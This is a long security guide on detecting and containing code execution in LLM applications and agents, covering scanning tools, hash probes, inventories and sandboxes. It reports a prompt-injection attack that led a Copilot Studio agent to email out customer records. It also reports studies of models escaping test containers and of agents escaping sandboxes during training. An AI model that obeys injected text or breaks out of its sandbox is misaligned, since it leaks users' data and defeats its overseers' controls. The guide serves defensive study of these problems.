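Firms often use chat applications without knowing whether the applications run code that the model writes. A vendor may say only that its product "analyses your data", and a framework can include an interpreter that the application's developers never noticed. An investigator can check which tools are declared in the application's settings, search the source code, or test how the running application behaves.

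In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) used their tool, LLMSmith, to search 11 frameworks for building language-model applications, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna. They then tested 51 applications on the web. The software they tested dates from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but developers of newer tools still compare their work with LLMSmith.

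### Tracing calls backwards

Only a few Python functions run text as code or start other programs. LLMSmith begins with these, such as `exec`, `eval` and `subprocess.run`, and works back towards the user:

1. It searches the whole project for files that contain the function's name.
2. It builds a call graph for those files alone.
3. It looks in the graph for a function that calls the one it started from, and adds this caller to the chain.
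4. It repeats the first three steps with the caller as the new starting point.
5. It stops when it reaches a function that accepts a user's input and that application developers use directly, or when it finds no more callers.
6. A researcher reads each chain, checks whether a user could influence what reaches the interpreter, and tries it on a local copy.

In LangChain, for example, LLMSmith started at `exec` and found that the method `PythonAstREPLTool._run` calls it. It then traced the calls back to `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, which developers use to build an assistant that answers questions about a table. The function's name doesn't indicate that the assistant runs Python. The calls were also hard to trace because LangChain calls `_run` only indirectly, through an object that `create_pandas_dataframe_agent` returns. LLMSmith has special rules for such indirect calls, and they worked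 for six of the eight indirect calls in the study.

Working backwards saves time because most files in a large framework have nothing to do with running code. LLMSmith builds its call graphs with an existing program, PyCG. When PyCG analysed whole frameworks, it took more than an hour on four of the 11 and found only 13 chains in the rest. LLMSmith found 51 chains across all 11 in under a minute.

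The 51 chains led back to 18 functions that application developers use. From these, the researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. The counts differ because several chains can lead to the same function, and one function can have several flaws. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities.

Liu, Deng and colleagues give two error rates for LLMSmith, 2.0% and 13.7%, and call both false positive rates. The 2.0% is the one chain out of 51 that LLMSmith extracted incorrectly, which can happen when, for instance, it confuses two functions with the same name. The 13.7% is the seven chains that the researchers could not use to run arbitrary code, presumably including the incorrectly extracted one. In the other six, the calls were real, but either a user could not control what reached the interpreter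 or the framework had some protection.

The relevant rate depends on whether the test is for vulnerabilities or for the ability to run code. Auto-GPT accounts for two of the 51 chains but none of the vulnerabilities, because it ran the model's Python in a separate container. Those two chains are false alarms in a search for vulnerabilities, but they correctly identify an application that runs code.

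### Newer tools for source code

LLMSmith did much worse on complete applications. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it on 20 popular open-source agents. Only 10 of its 342 reports were real vulnerabilities, a precision of 2.9%. In many of the false reports, users had no control over what reached the dangerous function. In others, the agent's developers had added a check that LLMSmith did not recognise, or LLMSmith had linked unrelated functions because their names matched.

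AgentFuzz reads an agent's code and also runs the agent. A language model writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use a particular tool. AgentFuzz measures how close the agent comes to the dangerous function and revises the request. If the agent reaches the function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless instruction, such as printing the number 1, and checks whether the function receives it. AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 agents tested, with no false alarms, in about 69 hours of processor time.

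Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate AgentFuzz's recall, the share of real flaws it finds, at 97%. This is probably too high, because 34 of the 35 flaws on the list they measured it against were ones AgentFuzz itself had found. They also examined 83 calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. If that rate held for all of the roughly 790 calls it passed, it would have missed about 10 flaws and found about 77% of the total. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but checking the passed calls is a fairer test than using the list. The missed flaw was in an agent called Devika, which stored text from one message and ran it only after receiving a second message. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) addresses a related problem, flaws that involve several tools in one workflow.

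He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, presented in April 2026, trace data forwards. Their tool treats the model's output as untrusted and follows it through the program to any of 236 functions that run code, query databases, or use files or the network. A language model then discards findings in which users can't influence the prompt or the program already makes the output safe. The researchers compared three tools on 35 known vulnerabilities. The split by type below comes from their individual results:

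| Tool | Code injection flaws found | Other flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 17 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 of 22 | 4 of 13 |
| TaintP2X | 18 of 22 | 9 of 13 |

TaintP2X found 27 of the 35 flaws and LLMSmith, an older tool, found 17, but most of the gap comes from kinds of flaw that LLMSmith was not built to find. LLMSmith did almost as well on flaws that involve running code, though it had an advantage because it had originally found some of the 35 flaws. AgentFuzz could not analyse 23 of the 35 cases, mostly because they were in frameworks and it tests complete applications.

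TaintP2X's main advantage over LLMSmith is probably that reviewers spend less time on false alarms. In a search of 4,772 public repositories, 78 of its 114 findings (68%) were correct. The language model's filtering cut false alarms from 168 to 36, but it also cut correct findings from 95 to 78. He and colleagues count only four correct findings as wrongly discarded, which does not match the drop of 17.

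A reviewer who searches code for calls that run commands can easily read too much into a match. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the example of three tools that each contain the same call. One passes on text from the agent, one replaces that text with a fixed command, and one checks it against an allowlist. A search for the call would match all three.

In 67 agent repositories, Cui's tool found 23,866 calls that might run code, use files or the network, or do something else sensitive. It could trace an input to 41% of them. Cui reproduced 22 such behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had adequate protection under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many calls are vulnerable.

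Automated judgments about safeguards also need checking. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool in Python and traces the tool's inputs to functions such as `eval`. If it finds a safeguard along that path, it multiplies the warning's confidence score by 0.2. It accepts `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as a safeguard. That check helps if the program requires a number, but checking that an input is text gives no protection if the program then runs the text.

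*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that reading an application's source code can't always establish whether it runs code. The owner may have disabled an interpreter that is in the source, or connected one that isn't. The source code of many commercial applications also isn't public.

### Asking for a hash

An investigator can instead ask the running application to compute something. This requires the owner's permission, preferably in writing, because even a harmless test means trying to run a program on someone else's computer. If another company hosts the application, that company's rules may apply too. Without permission, an investigator can still test their own copy of an open-source application.

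Liu, Deng and colleagues used local copies for their experiments on harm to users and reported the flaws they found to the developers. But their tests of the 51 applications involved public services, and their ethics statement does not mention asking the owners first. This part of their method is not a good example for a firm's security staff to follow.

Asking an application to run a program and looking at the answer is an unreliable test, because language models can invent plausible output. Researchers asked one application to print some lines from a file, and it produced lines that looked odd. Its developer confirmed that the application could not run code and had made the lines up.

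A better probe asks for a hash. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code. The tester first creates a random string and its hash on their own computer:

```python
import hashlib, secrets
text = secrets.token_hex(16)
print(text)
print(hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest())
```

The tester then asks the application for the SHA-256 hash of that string and checks all 64 characters of the answer. There is practically no chance of guessing the hash correctly, since there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

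The string has to be new because models memorize well-known results. In *The Token Games* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a puzzle that would normally require searching through about four billion numbers and calculating a hash for each. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling the answer, a number from the first block of Bitcoin's public ledger.

A model without tools would have to work through the hash calculation in text, and one mistake would make the result wrong. Pai and Xian (2026) studied this in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* using MD5, an older hash function that takes 64 rounds of arithmetic for a short text. They divided the calculation into 196 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would get all 196 right about 14% of the time.

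Next, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, carried the intermediate numbers from step to step while ordinary software did the arithmetic. With one provider's service, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no hash, although some of these were abandoned development runs. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the software, and the pair could still compute a correct hash.

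Testers can no longer assume that a language model needs an exact calculator to compute a hash. A model is still very unlikely to manage it in an ordinary chat reply, because Pai and Xian needed a purpose-built loop of nearly 200 calls. It is more likely with a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, so a correct hash after three seconds is better evidence of code execution than one after ten minutes.

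The tester can also use a longer string. MD5 and SHA-256 process text in blocks of 64 bytes, so a 200-character string needs four blocks instead of one. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of computing the MD5 hash correctly without running code falls from 14% to about 0.04%. However, the model is more likely to miscopy a long string into its program, which would make an application that can run code fail the test.

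### Why decoding and arithmetic are weaker probes

LLMSmith gave each application three problems and required two correct answers. The problems were to hash a random string, decode a short piece of base85 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters), and do a calculation with numbers of up to eight digits. Allowing one mistake was sensible in 2023, when models without tools did badly at all three.

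Current reasoning models can often do the decoding and the arithmetic in text, without running code. Base85 turns each group of five characters into four bytes independently, so a short string takes only a few small calculations. Long multiplication also takes few steps compared with a hash. Pai and Xian found that gpt-oss-120b almost always got 32-bit arithmetic right when it could reason at length, and that taking the majority of three answers removed most of the remaining errors.

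If a model without tools gets the decoding right 80% of the time and the arithmetic right 80% of the time, independently, it would pass LLMSmith's test 64% of the time without ever producing a correct hash. If 20% of applications can run code and those pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 64% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that an application can run code from 20% to only 26%. Testers would do better to ask for the hashes of two different strings and ignore the easier questions.

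### What a failed probe is worth

An application that can run code may still fail a hash probe, because the model may decide not to use its tool or may write a faulty program. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the application can run code, and an application with this ability runs the code 70% of the time. Suppose also that an application without it always fails. After n independent failures, the probability that the application can run code is:

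0.2 × 0.3ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.8)

If failures are independent, one failed probe lowers the probability that the application runs code from 20% to about 7%, and three lower it to about 0.7%. But failures often share a cause. The developer may have told the model to avoid its tools, the interpreter may be available only after the user uploads a file, or a filter may block anything that looks like a request for code. Any of these would make similar probes fail every time, so repeating them would add little evidence.

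*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such instructions on six open models. Telling a model to use tools sparingly usually reduced its tool calls even on hard tasks, where it needed them. When asked to reason before acting, Llama-3.1-8B described the calls it would make but hardly ever made a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. An application with either problem could fail many hash probes in a row and still have a working interpreter.

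Suppose that a fifth of the applications that can run code never do so for this kind of probe, and the rest do so 87.5% of the time. The average is still 70%, but repeated failures are now much less informative:

| Failed probes | Probability if failures are independent | Probability if a fifth of capable applications never respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
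| 3 | 0.7% | 4.8% |

More failures would never bring the last column below about 4.8%, so changing the conditions is more useful than repeating the question. The tester could upload a small spreadsheet and ask for a chart before asking for the hash, try a different type of account, or come back another day in case the interpreter was down.

The probability after a failed probe also depends on the starting probability. If a reviewer starts at 60% because they have already found a call chain in the source, one failed probe only lowers the probability to about 31%. The reviewer should then find out why the probe failed before concluding that the application can't run code.

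The LLMSmith researchers could not exploit 34 of the 51 applications, but only 10 of those 34 lacked the ability to run code. Another 13 malfunctioned, 3 restricted what users could type, 2 had protections around the code, and 6 could not be exploited for other or unknown reasons.

### What a correct hash leaves open

A correct hash doesn't show where the code ran, because every computer produces the same hash. The program might have run in the application's main server process, in an empty container, on the model provider's machine, or even on the tester's own computer. The two protected applications in the LLMSmith study used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in the user's web browser, so the model's code never reached the server.

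An application may pass a hash probe without having a general interpreter. Docs.rs' *vex_llm/tools/hash.rs* describes a ready-made tool for agents that only computes SHA-256 and SHA-512 hashes. A model with this tool could pass every hash probe, but it could not use the tool to open a file or start another program. To rule this out, the tester could ask for the sum of all the digits in the hashes of the numbers from 1 to 500. That takes a few lines of Python but would require 500 separate calls to the hash tool.

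The hash also doesn't show what permissions the program has. Computing a hash requires no files, network access or credentials, so a program with access to a customer database would give the same answer as one with access to nothing.

In the LLMSmith study, 20 of the 51 applications passed the three-question test. The researchers then tested in further stages how much control an attacker could gain. They found 17 applications exploitable, 16 through code execution and one through database commands. Seven of the 16 had no effective restrictions, and the researchers had to get past some restriction in the other nine.

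The 17 exploitable applications are a third of the total, but that share is weak evidence about applications in general, because the researchers looked for ones likely to be vulnerable. They could exploit 14 of the 24 applications they chose after finding a vulnerable function in the source code, but only 3 of the 27 they chose from public descriptions.

A tester doesn't need to attempt any of those further stages to find out where a probe ran. The owner can look up which process handled it and which account that process used, which is usually quicker and safer than working it out from outside.

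## Inventories of AI systems and their tool settings

A hash probe tests one application at a time, which is too slow for a firm with hundreds of agents. The firm can instead build an inventory, a list of its AI systems with the tools and permissions each one declares. An inventory covers many more systems than probing, but the declarations can be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

Firms often don't know which agents they have. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments. Just over half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, and the vendor found some of these servers on machines outside the central inventory.

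### Where the information comes from

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud platform's records | The tools, permissions and owner of each registered agent | Agents that somebody built elsewhere |
| Files and programs on employees' machines | Installed agents and the MCP servers in their settings | Home-made scripts; settings inside a project's folder |
| Source code | The tools a developer gave an agent, and links between agents | Tools added later; products whose code the firm doesn't have |
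| A model server's replies | Whether the model can request tools | Whether any software acts on the requests |

Google Cloud's AI Protection service lists the assets that Google's AI management tools track and infers others, such as ordinary servers that process AI data. But it identifies MCP servers only if they are in a catalogue called Agent Registry, so it would presumably miss one that a developer started without registering.

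An inventory tool can look for settings files in known places on employees' machines. Claude Code lists its MCP servers in `.claude.json` in the user's home folder, and Codex uses `.codex/config.toml`. Many agents also read a file such as `.mcp.json` inside each project, so a tool that checks only the home folder will miss some servers.

The simplest way to check source code is to search for imports of agent frameworks, such as LangGraph or CrewAI. This finds programs that may contain an agent but doesn't list the agent's tools. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws a graph of a program's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. In one example, a research agent has only a web search tool but can hand its task to a second agent that can send email. The graph shows that text from a web page could influence an email, which a list of the first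 agent's tools would not show. It also shows that the email tool always requires approval.

AgentFlow found 238 risks in 5,399 real programs where a prompt could lead to the use of a powerful tool. Some of these may never occur in practice, because the model chooses which tools to call only when the program runs, so AgentFlow includes every path the program permits.

A declaration can also list tools that a model cannot call and omit tools that it can. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an MCP server for ServiceNow, a business software platform, whose settings file lists 93 tools. According to the paper, 11 of these have no implementation and the server adds one that is not listed, so a model can call 83.

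### Microsoft Defender's inventory

Defender keeps records of agents in a table called `AgentsInfo`. Microsoft's list of columns includes `DeclaredTools`, `McpServers`, `Skills`, `Permissions`, `SharedWith` (the users and groups who have access) and `Triggers`. The table covers agents registered with Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing them. Microsoft gives this query for listing them:

```
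AgentsInfo
| summarize arg_max(Timestamp, *) by AgentId
| where LifecycleStatus != "Deleted"
```

The second line keeps only the newest row for each agent, because the table stores repeated snapshots. If an agent's owner removed its Python tool in June, a search of every row for "Python" would still return the May snapshot, and a reviewer might waste time on a tool the agent no longer has. After an incident, though, the old snapshots could show whether the agent had the tool on the day in question.

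The last two lines of the query pick each agent's newest row and then drop the rows marked "Deleted". In the reverse order, the query would find an earlier snapshot of each deleted agent and list the agent as if it still existed.

In June 2026, Microsoft added a preview of local agent discovery, which finds supported agents on employees' computers. It needs no extra software if the computer already runs Defender with the right licence and settings. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry lists the agent's version, user and device, whether the agent approves its own actions, and any MCP servers that Defender detected.

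Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. In Microsoft's example, a person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders appears in the inventory once. Each project can have its own MCP servers, so the single entry may not describe all 15 projects.

The June documentation also says that local discovery provides "discovery and investigation capabilities only". It does not include alerts or posture assessment (judging whether an agent's settings are safe). A security team could find out that an agent approved its own actions, but someone had to search for this and decide whether it mattered. Shteinberg (2026) points out in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that teams could turn such a search into their own alert rule.

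Microsoft has since filled much of this gap. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's notes, lists a July preview of risk ratings for agents, including local ones. In November, Microsoft's *defender news* announced that runtime protection, a separate feature that monitors local agents and raises alerts, was generally available on Windows. The company also extended posture assessment, in preview, to agents built on Amazon, Google and Anthropic platforms that the customer has connected to Agent 365.

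Shteinberg's announcement for Microsoft covers Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation mentions only Windows. A firm with Macs should install a supported agent on one and check that the agent appears in the inventory.

### Finding agents that are not on the list

Defender looks for named products, such as Codex and Cursor, but an employee can also write an agent in a few dozen lines of Python, with no installer or familiar name. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, partly to find such agents. Every hour, it checks which programs are connected to AI services, whether those programs have started a command line, and what settings they have. It compares the results with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.

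The catalogue is necessary because many ordinary programs behave like agents. A JavaScript package installer, for instance, holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis define an agent's "behavioural twin" as a program that behaves like the agent but communicates with a non-AI service.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents, three other AI programs and nine harmless workloads, running each five times on one workstation. Two simple rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these, and it found every agent in most runs. The researchers acknowledge that the test is too small to give a reliable error rate, but it is good evidence that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent.

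Agent Detector's main weakness is that it can miss agents that run between scans. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool relies on Windows' temporary record of the domain names that programs have looked up, which keeps the service's name for only one to five minutes. In the tests, a scan detected an intermittently active agent about one time in three. If the scans were independent, at least one of eight would detect it with a probability of 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%. But hourly scans could all miss an agent that always runs at ten past the hour.

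It also misses MCP servers in project settings and agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux on a Windows computer. Defender seems the better choice for well-known products because it links each agent to the accounts and cloud resources its user can access. Agent Detector is more likely to detect home-made scripts.

Both methods can find the name of an MCP server in a settings file, but the file usually doesn't list the server's tools. To get that list, an inventory tool has to start the server, which runs whatever command the file contains. Snyk's inventory tool, Agent Scan, does this after showing the user each command and asking for permission, but automated scans have to use an option that skips the permission request. Snyk recommends using a sandbox for settings that come from someone else. Reading the commands without starting anything is even safer, and is often enough to decide which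 servers need further investigation.

### Flagging and ranking three agents

Suppose a firm's inventory contains three agents. A rule flags an agent if a tool's name contains a word such as "python", "interpreter", "shell" or "terminal", or if the application starts one of its MCP servers as a local program. The firm also gives each agent up to two points for its credentials, its network access and the range of people who can send it input:

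| | Build helper | Travel desk | Quote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | `run_shell` | `find_terminal` | `calculate` |
| MCP servers | A linter, started locally | None | None |
| Credentials | Can change source code (2) | None (0) | Can read the customer database (1) |
| Network access | One package site (1) | One flight information service (1) | Any address (2) |
| Who can send input | Eight developers (0) | All employees (1) | Any visitor to the website (2) |
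| Does the rule flag it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total points | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The rule correctly flags the build helper, which can run any command. It wrongly flags the travel desk, whose `find_terminal` tool only looks up which airport terminal a flight uses. It misses the quote assistant because nothing in the record shows that its `calculate` tool evaluates formulas as Python, as the calculator in LoLLMs does.

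The quote assistant also has the most points. If the firm ranks only the agents that the rule flags, it will start with the build helper and never look at the quote assistant, which is more dangerous. It would do better to rank every agent and have somebody read the code behind the highest-ranked agents' tools, whatever the tools are called.

These points are crude, but the factors match real problems. Microsoft (2026) reports repeatedly seeing agents that people had shared too broadly, made accessible without a login or given excessive privileges.

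Each factor is harder to fill in than the table suggests:

- **Credentials.** A local agent may have no cloud permissions of its own but inherit its user's. Shteinberg shows a ChatGPT desktop application that could reach stored files, servers and an encryption key through one Amazon account.
- **Network access.** `AgentsInfo` has no separate column for the addresses that an agent's programs can contact. Its `Endpoints` column describes the addresses of the agent itself. A reviewer would probably have to get this information from the sandbox's settings.
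- **Input.** If the build helper reads bug reports from the public, strangers can send it input even though only eight developers can open it. Its total would rise to 5, level with the quote assistant. The `SharedWith` column would still list only the developers.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions and how they depend on one another. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. According to *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), bills of materials for AI systems can also record models, datasets, prompts, frameworks and settings for running the model.

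| Information | What it shows about running code |
|---|---|
| Package names and versions | Whether an interpreter or agent framework is present, though the application may not use it |
| Model files and their hashes | Which exact files to scan for code |
| Prompts | Possibly an instruction to use a certain tool |
| Datasets and licences | Almost nothing |

Suppose the quote assistant's bill of materials correctly lists Python, a web framework and a language model. A reader still couldn't tell that the application passes customers' formulas to Python. The risk comes from how the developer connected the components and what permissions the application has, and a list of components doesn't record either. A developer could add this information in a free-form note, but other firms' software wouldn't be programmed to look for it.

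Several researchers have proposed bills of materials for agents. *MCP Pitfall Lab* proposes recording each tool's name, description, high-risk arguments and approval steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a sample entry for an MCP server that manages files. The entry lists the name, version, hash and permissions, which in this case are to read `/data` and write to `/tmp`. This proposal is still a concept, with no software to produce or check such entries.

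A permissions field would be the most useful addition for judging what running code could do, but only if something enforces it. A local MCP server normally has its user's permissions, so a server that declares access only to `/data` could still read the user's other files unless a sandbox prevents it.

AgentFlow generates its bill of materials from source code, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the developer's description. It supports five frameworks but doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code. For those, a firm would still need an inventory of employees' machines.

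### Model servers that advertise tool use

Some model servers describe their abilities to anyone who can connect to them. One such server, Ollama, normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but its owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days. More than 48% of them advertised tool calling.

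The capability field shows only that a model can produce a tool call, so SentinelLABS goes too far in describing tool calling as enabling these hosts to execute code. If a stranger sends an Ollama server a question and a list of tools, the server returns the tool call to the stranger's own software. Code runs on the owner's side only if the owner has connected the model to an application that acts on its tool calls, and the capability field does not record whether the owner has done so.

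A server that doesn't advertise tool calling may still be part of a system that runs code, because an application such as LoLLMs can find tool calls in a model's ordinary text. The tool-calling field is therefore a reason to look for a connected application, but it is weak evidence of whether the system runs code.

The number of hosts open at any one time was probably far below the total of 175,000. That total covers almost ten months, 36% of the hosts appeared only once, and about 13% produced nearly 76% of the observations.

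Not every open server is usable, either. In an earlier survey, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found about 10,600 open Ollama servers and sent each two simple questions. Only about 1,500, or 14%, answered at least one. More than a quarter of the servers were not on Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections), so a firm scanning its own network for them should check every port.

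These servers can be dangerous even if they never run an attacker's code. A stranger can use the owner's computing power for free and, if the model is connected to the firm's documents, may be able to ask the model for their contents.

### Attackers want the same list

An attacker who has reached an agent also needs to know what it can do. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* describes attackers identifying an agent's tools to learn which data it can reach and whether it could send that data out, for example by email. They may find the tools listed in a dashboard or a settings file, according to MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, or ask the agent what tools it has.

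In 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an exercise summarised in PromptRiskDB's *Tool Definitions*. They found an email inbox that the agent managed and used prompt injection to learn about its tools and data sources. They then had it retrieve private customer records and send them out with its email tool. Microsoft fixed the problem, though other prompts may still work.

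An attacker who obtains an inventory gets this information for every agent at once, and a ranking shows which ones to attack first. The inventory may also contain passwords. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that people often leave credentials for other services in agents' settings files for convenience. An inventory should record which credential an agent uses and where the firm keeps it, but never the credential itself. Only staff who need the inventory should have access to it.

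A firm should also check what its inventory tool sends to outside parties. Agent Scan, for example, shares skills and the names and descriptions of tools with Snyk for analysis. This may be acceptable, but it gives Snyk part of the firm's inventory.

Keeping the inventory secret won't protect the quote assistant for long, because any visitor to the website can ask the assistant what tools it has. The firm still has to replace `calculate` with a tool that does only arithmetic, or move it somewhere without the database credentials or open network access.

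## Isolating, limiting and monitoring executed code

The harm an interpreter can do depends mostly on what its programs can access, so a firm that has found one needs to know what environment it runs in.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates two jobs of a sandbox. The first is to protect the host, the computer the sandbox runs on, from the program inside. The second is to stop the program from sending out the data it has been given or attacking other people's computers. A sandbox that protects the host perfectly can still let the program do either of these things.

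### What the sandbox shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, and other programs request these through system calls. If the model's code uses the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel may give the code control of the whole machine. The main kinds of isolation differ in how much they share with the host:

| Isolation | What the code shares with the host | Main cost | Typical failure |
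|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the application's process | Everything, including memory and permissions | Almost none | The filter does not recognise a harmful program |
| Container | The kernel | Some set-up and starting time | Careless settings or an unpatched kernel |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower system calls; some software does not work | A flaw in the substitute kernel |
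| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | Longer starting time; memory for a second kernel | A flaw in that software, or too much access to other systems |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs it, but not that process's memory | Software has to be compiled for it | A flaw in the runtime, or host functions that permit too much |

A filter inside the process barely counts as isolation, as the flaw in the LoLLMs calculator showed.

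**Containers** give a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Simple mistakes, such as giving the container access to the host's files, can also allow one.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could escape from 18 containers, each with a known weakness. The containers ran inside virtual machines that would hold a model if it got out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, escaped in about half of its attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped from every container at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because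 the model had broken it during the attack.

These results don't show how often a model could escape from a well-configured, fully patched container, because the researchers added every weakness on purpose and nobody was watching for attacks. But the easier tasks used mistakes developers make in practice, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. The researchers advise developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" (Docker is the best-known container software) as insufficient by default.

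*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends making system files read-only, in addition to the precautions in OWASP's entry on code execution. The tampering that Park described took place within one session, so a separate sandbox for each session would not have stopped it. Park therefore also recommends disabling background processes or limiting them to specific operations.

**gVisor** handles a container's system calls itself and passes far fewer to the host's kernel, so an attacker can reach less of that kernel. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that this slows some software and can break build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found flaws in gVisor's own network code.

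**Small virtual machines**, or microVMs, each have their own kernel. To reach the host, an attacker has to break out through the software that runs the virtual machine, which has far fewer points of attack than a full kernel. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, takes in the low hundreds of milliseconds to start one. If startup takes 200 milliseconds and the model's program runs for 50, the user waits 250 milliseconds instead of 50. For an agent that spends several seconds writing each program, the delay hardly matters, and one virtual machine can serve a whole session. *Tide* (2026) describes microVMs as the usual choice on hosted agent platforms, where unrelated customers share machines.

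**WebAssembly** is a format for programs that run inside another program, such as a web browser. The code gets one block of memory, cannot read anything outside it, and can use files or the network only through functions that the host program supplies. If one of these functions can read any file, the code can too, so *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) overstates the protection by calling it "bulletproof isolation". WebAssembly suits small calculations, but a data-analysis tool may need packages that nobody has compiled for it.

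A microVM is probably the best default for code from strangers, though it doesn't guarantee containment. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from October 2026 on several agents that escaped from different sandboxes during training.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of 11 coding agents, Claude Code's sandbox was optional in July 2026, OpenCode relied on permission rules, and Aider ran commands directly on the user's machine. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents from professional contacts, a start-up community and fellow students, and treats the figure as anecdotal.

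### Network access and credentials

Suppose the firm moves the quote assistant's `calculate` tool into a flawless microVM but leaves the tool with a key to the customer database, because each customer has a different discount. A visitor then gets the assistant to run a program that reads every customer's record. The database accepts the request because the key is valid, and the program sends the records to an outside address.

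If the firm blocks every address except the database's, the program can still print the records, and the assistant may include them in its answer to the visitor. In both cases, the data leak even though the program never leaves the virtual machine.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) demonstrated a similar leak in the hosted code interpreter of Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building agents. AWS ran the interpreter in Firecracker microVMs. It had advertised the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but the researchers found that the mode did not block all outbound communication. The microVM protected the host throughout, but the researchers' program used the interpreter's own cloud permissions to read invented customer records and keys and send them out.

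The damage in a real attack would have depended on those permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to its stored secrets. A developer who used that role could have given a tool for spreadsheet calculations access to most of the company's cloud data.

AWS's response changed several times:

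| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS released a first fix, which it had withdrawn by 17 November |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS said it would change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closed the gap |

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and pointed customers who needed complete isolation to a different network mode, which takes more work to set up. AWS had a reason to leave some access open, since customers wanted the interpreter to read their files in Amazon's storage service. But customers who had relied on the promise of complete isolation had little reason to reread the documentation. AWS was right to eventually fix the problem, though the fix took seven and a half months.

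Closing the network gap did not narrow the starter kit's permissions, so customers should still check what role their interpreter has. BeyondTrust notes that the interpreter can share a role with other parts of AgentCore that need much broader access.

A developer can also keep the real key out of the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* describes a system that does this with a proxy, a program outside the virtual machine that relays its network traffic:

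1. The sandbox holds a placeholder, a piece of text that is useless as a key.
2. The model's program sends a request containing the placeholder.
3. If the request is for an approved service, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.
4. The proxy removes the key from the reply if it appears there.

The program cannot copy a key it never receives, but it can still use the key through the proxy. If the key gives access to the whole customer database, the program can request every record. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from their system's guarantees for the same reason. For the quote assistant, the application could look up the customer's discount and give the sandbox only that number, so the sandbox would need neither a key nor a network connection.

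### Do people read approval requests?

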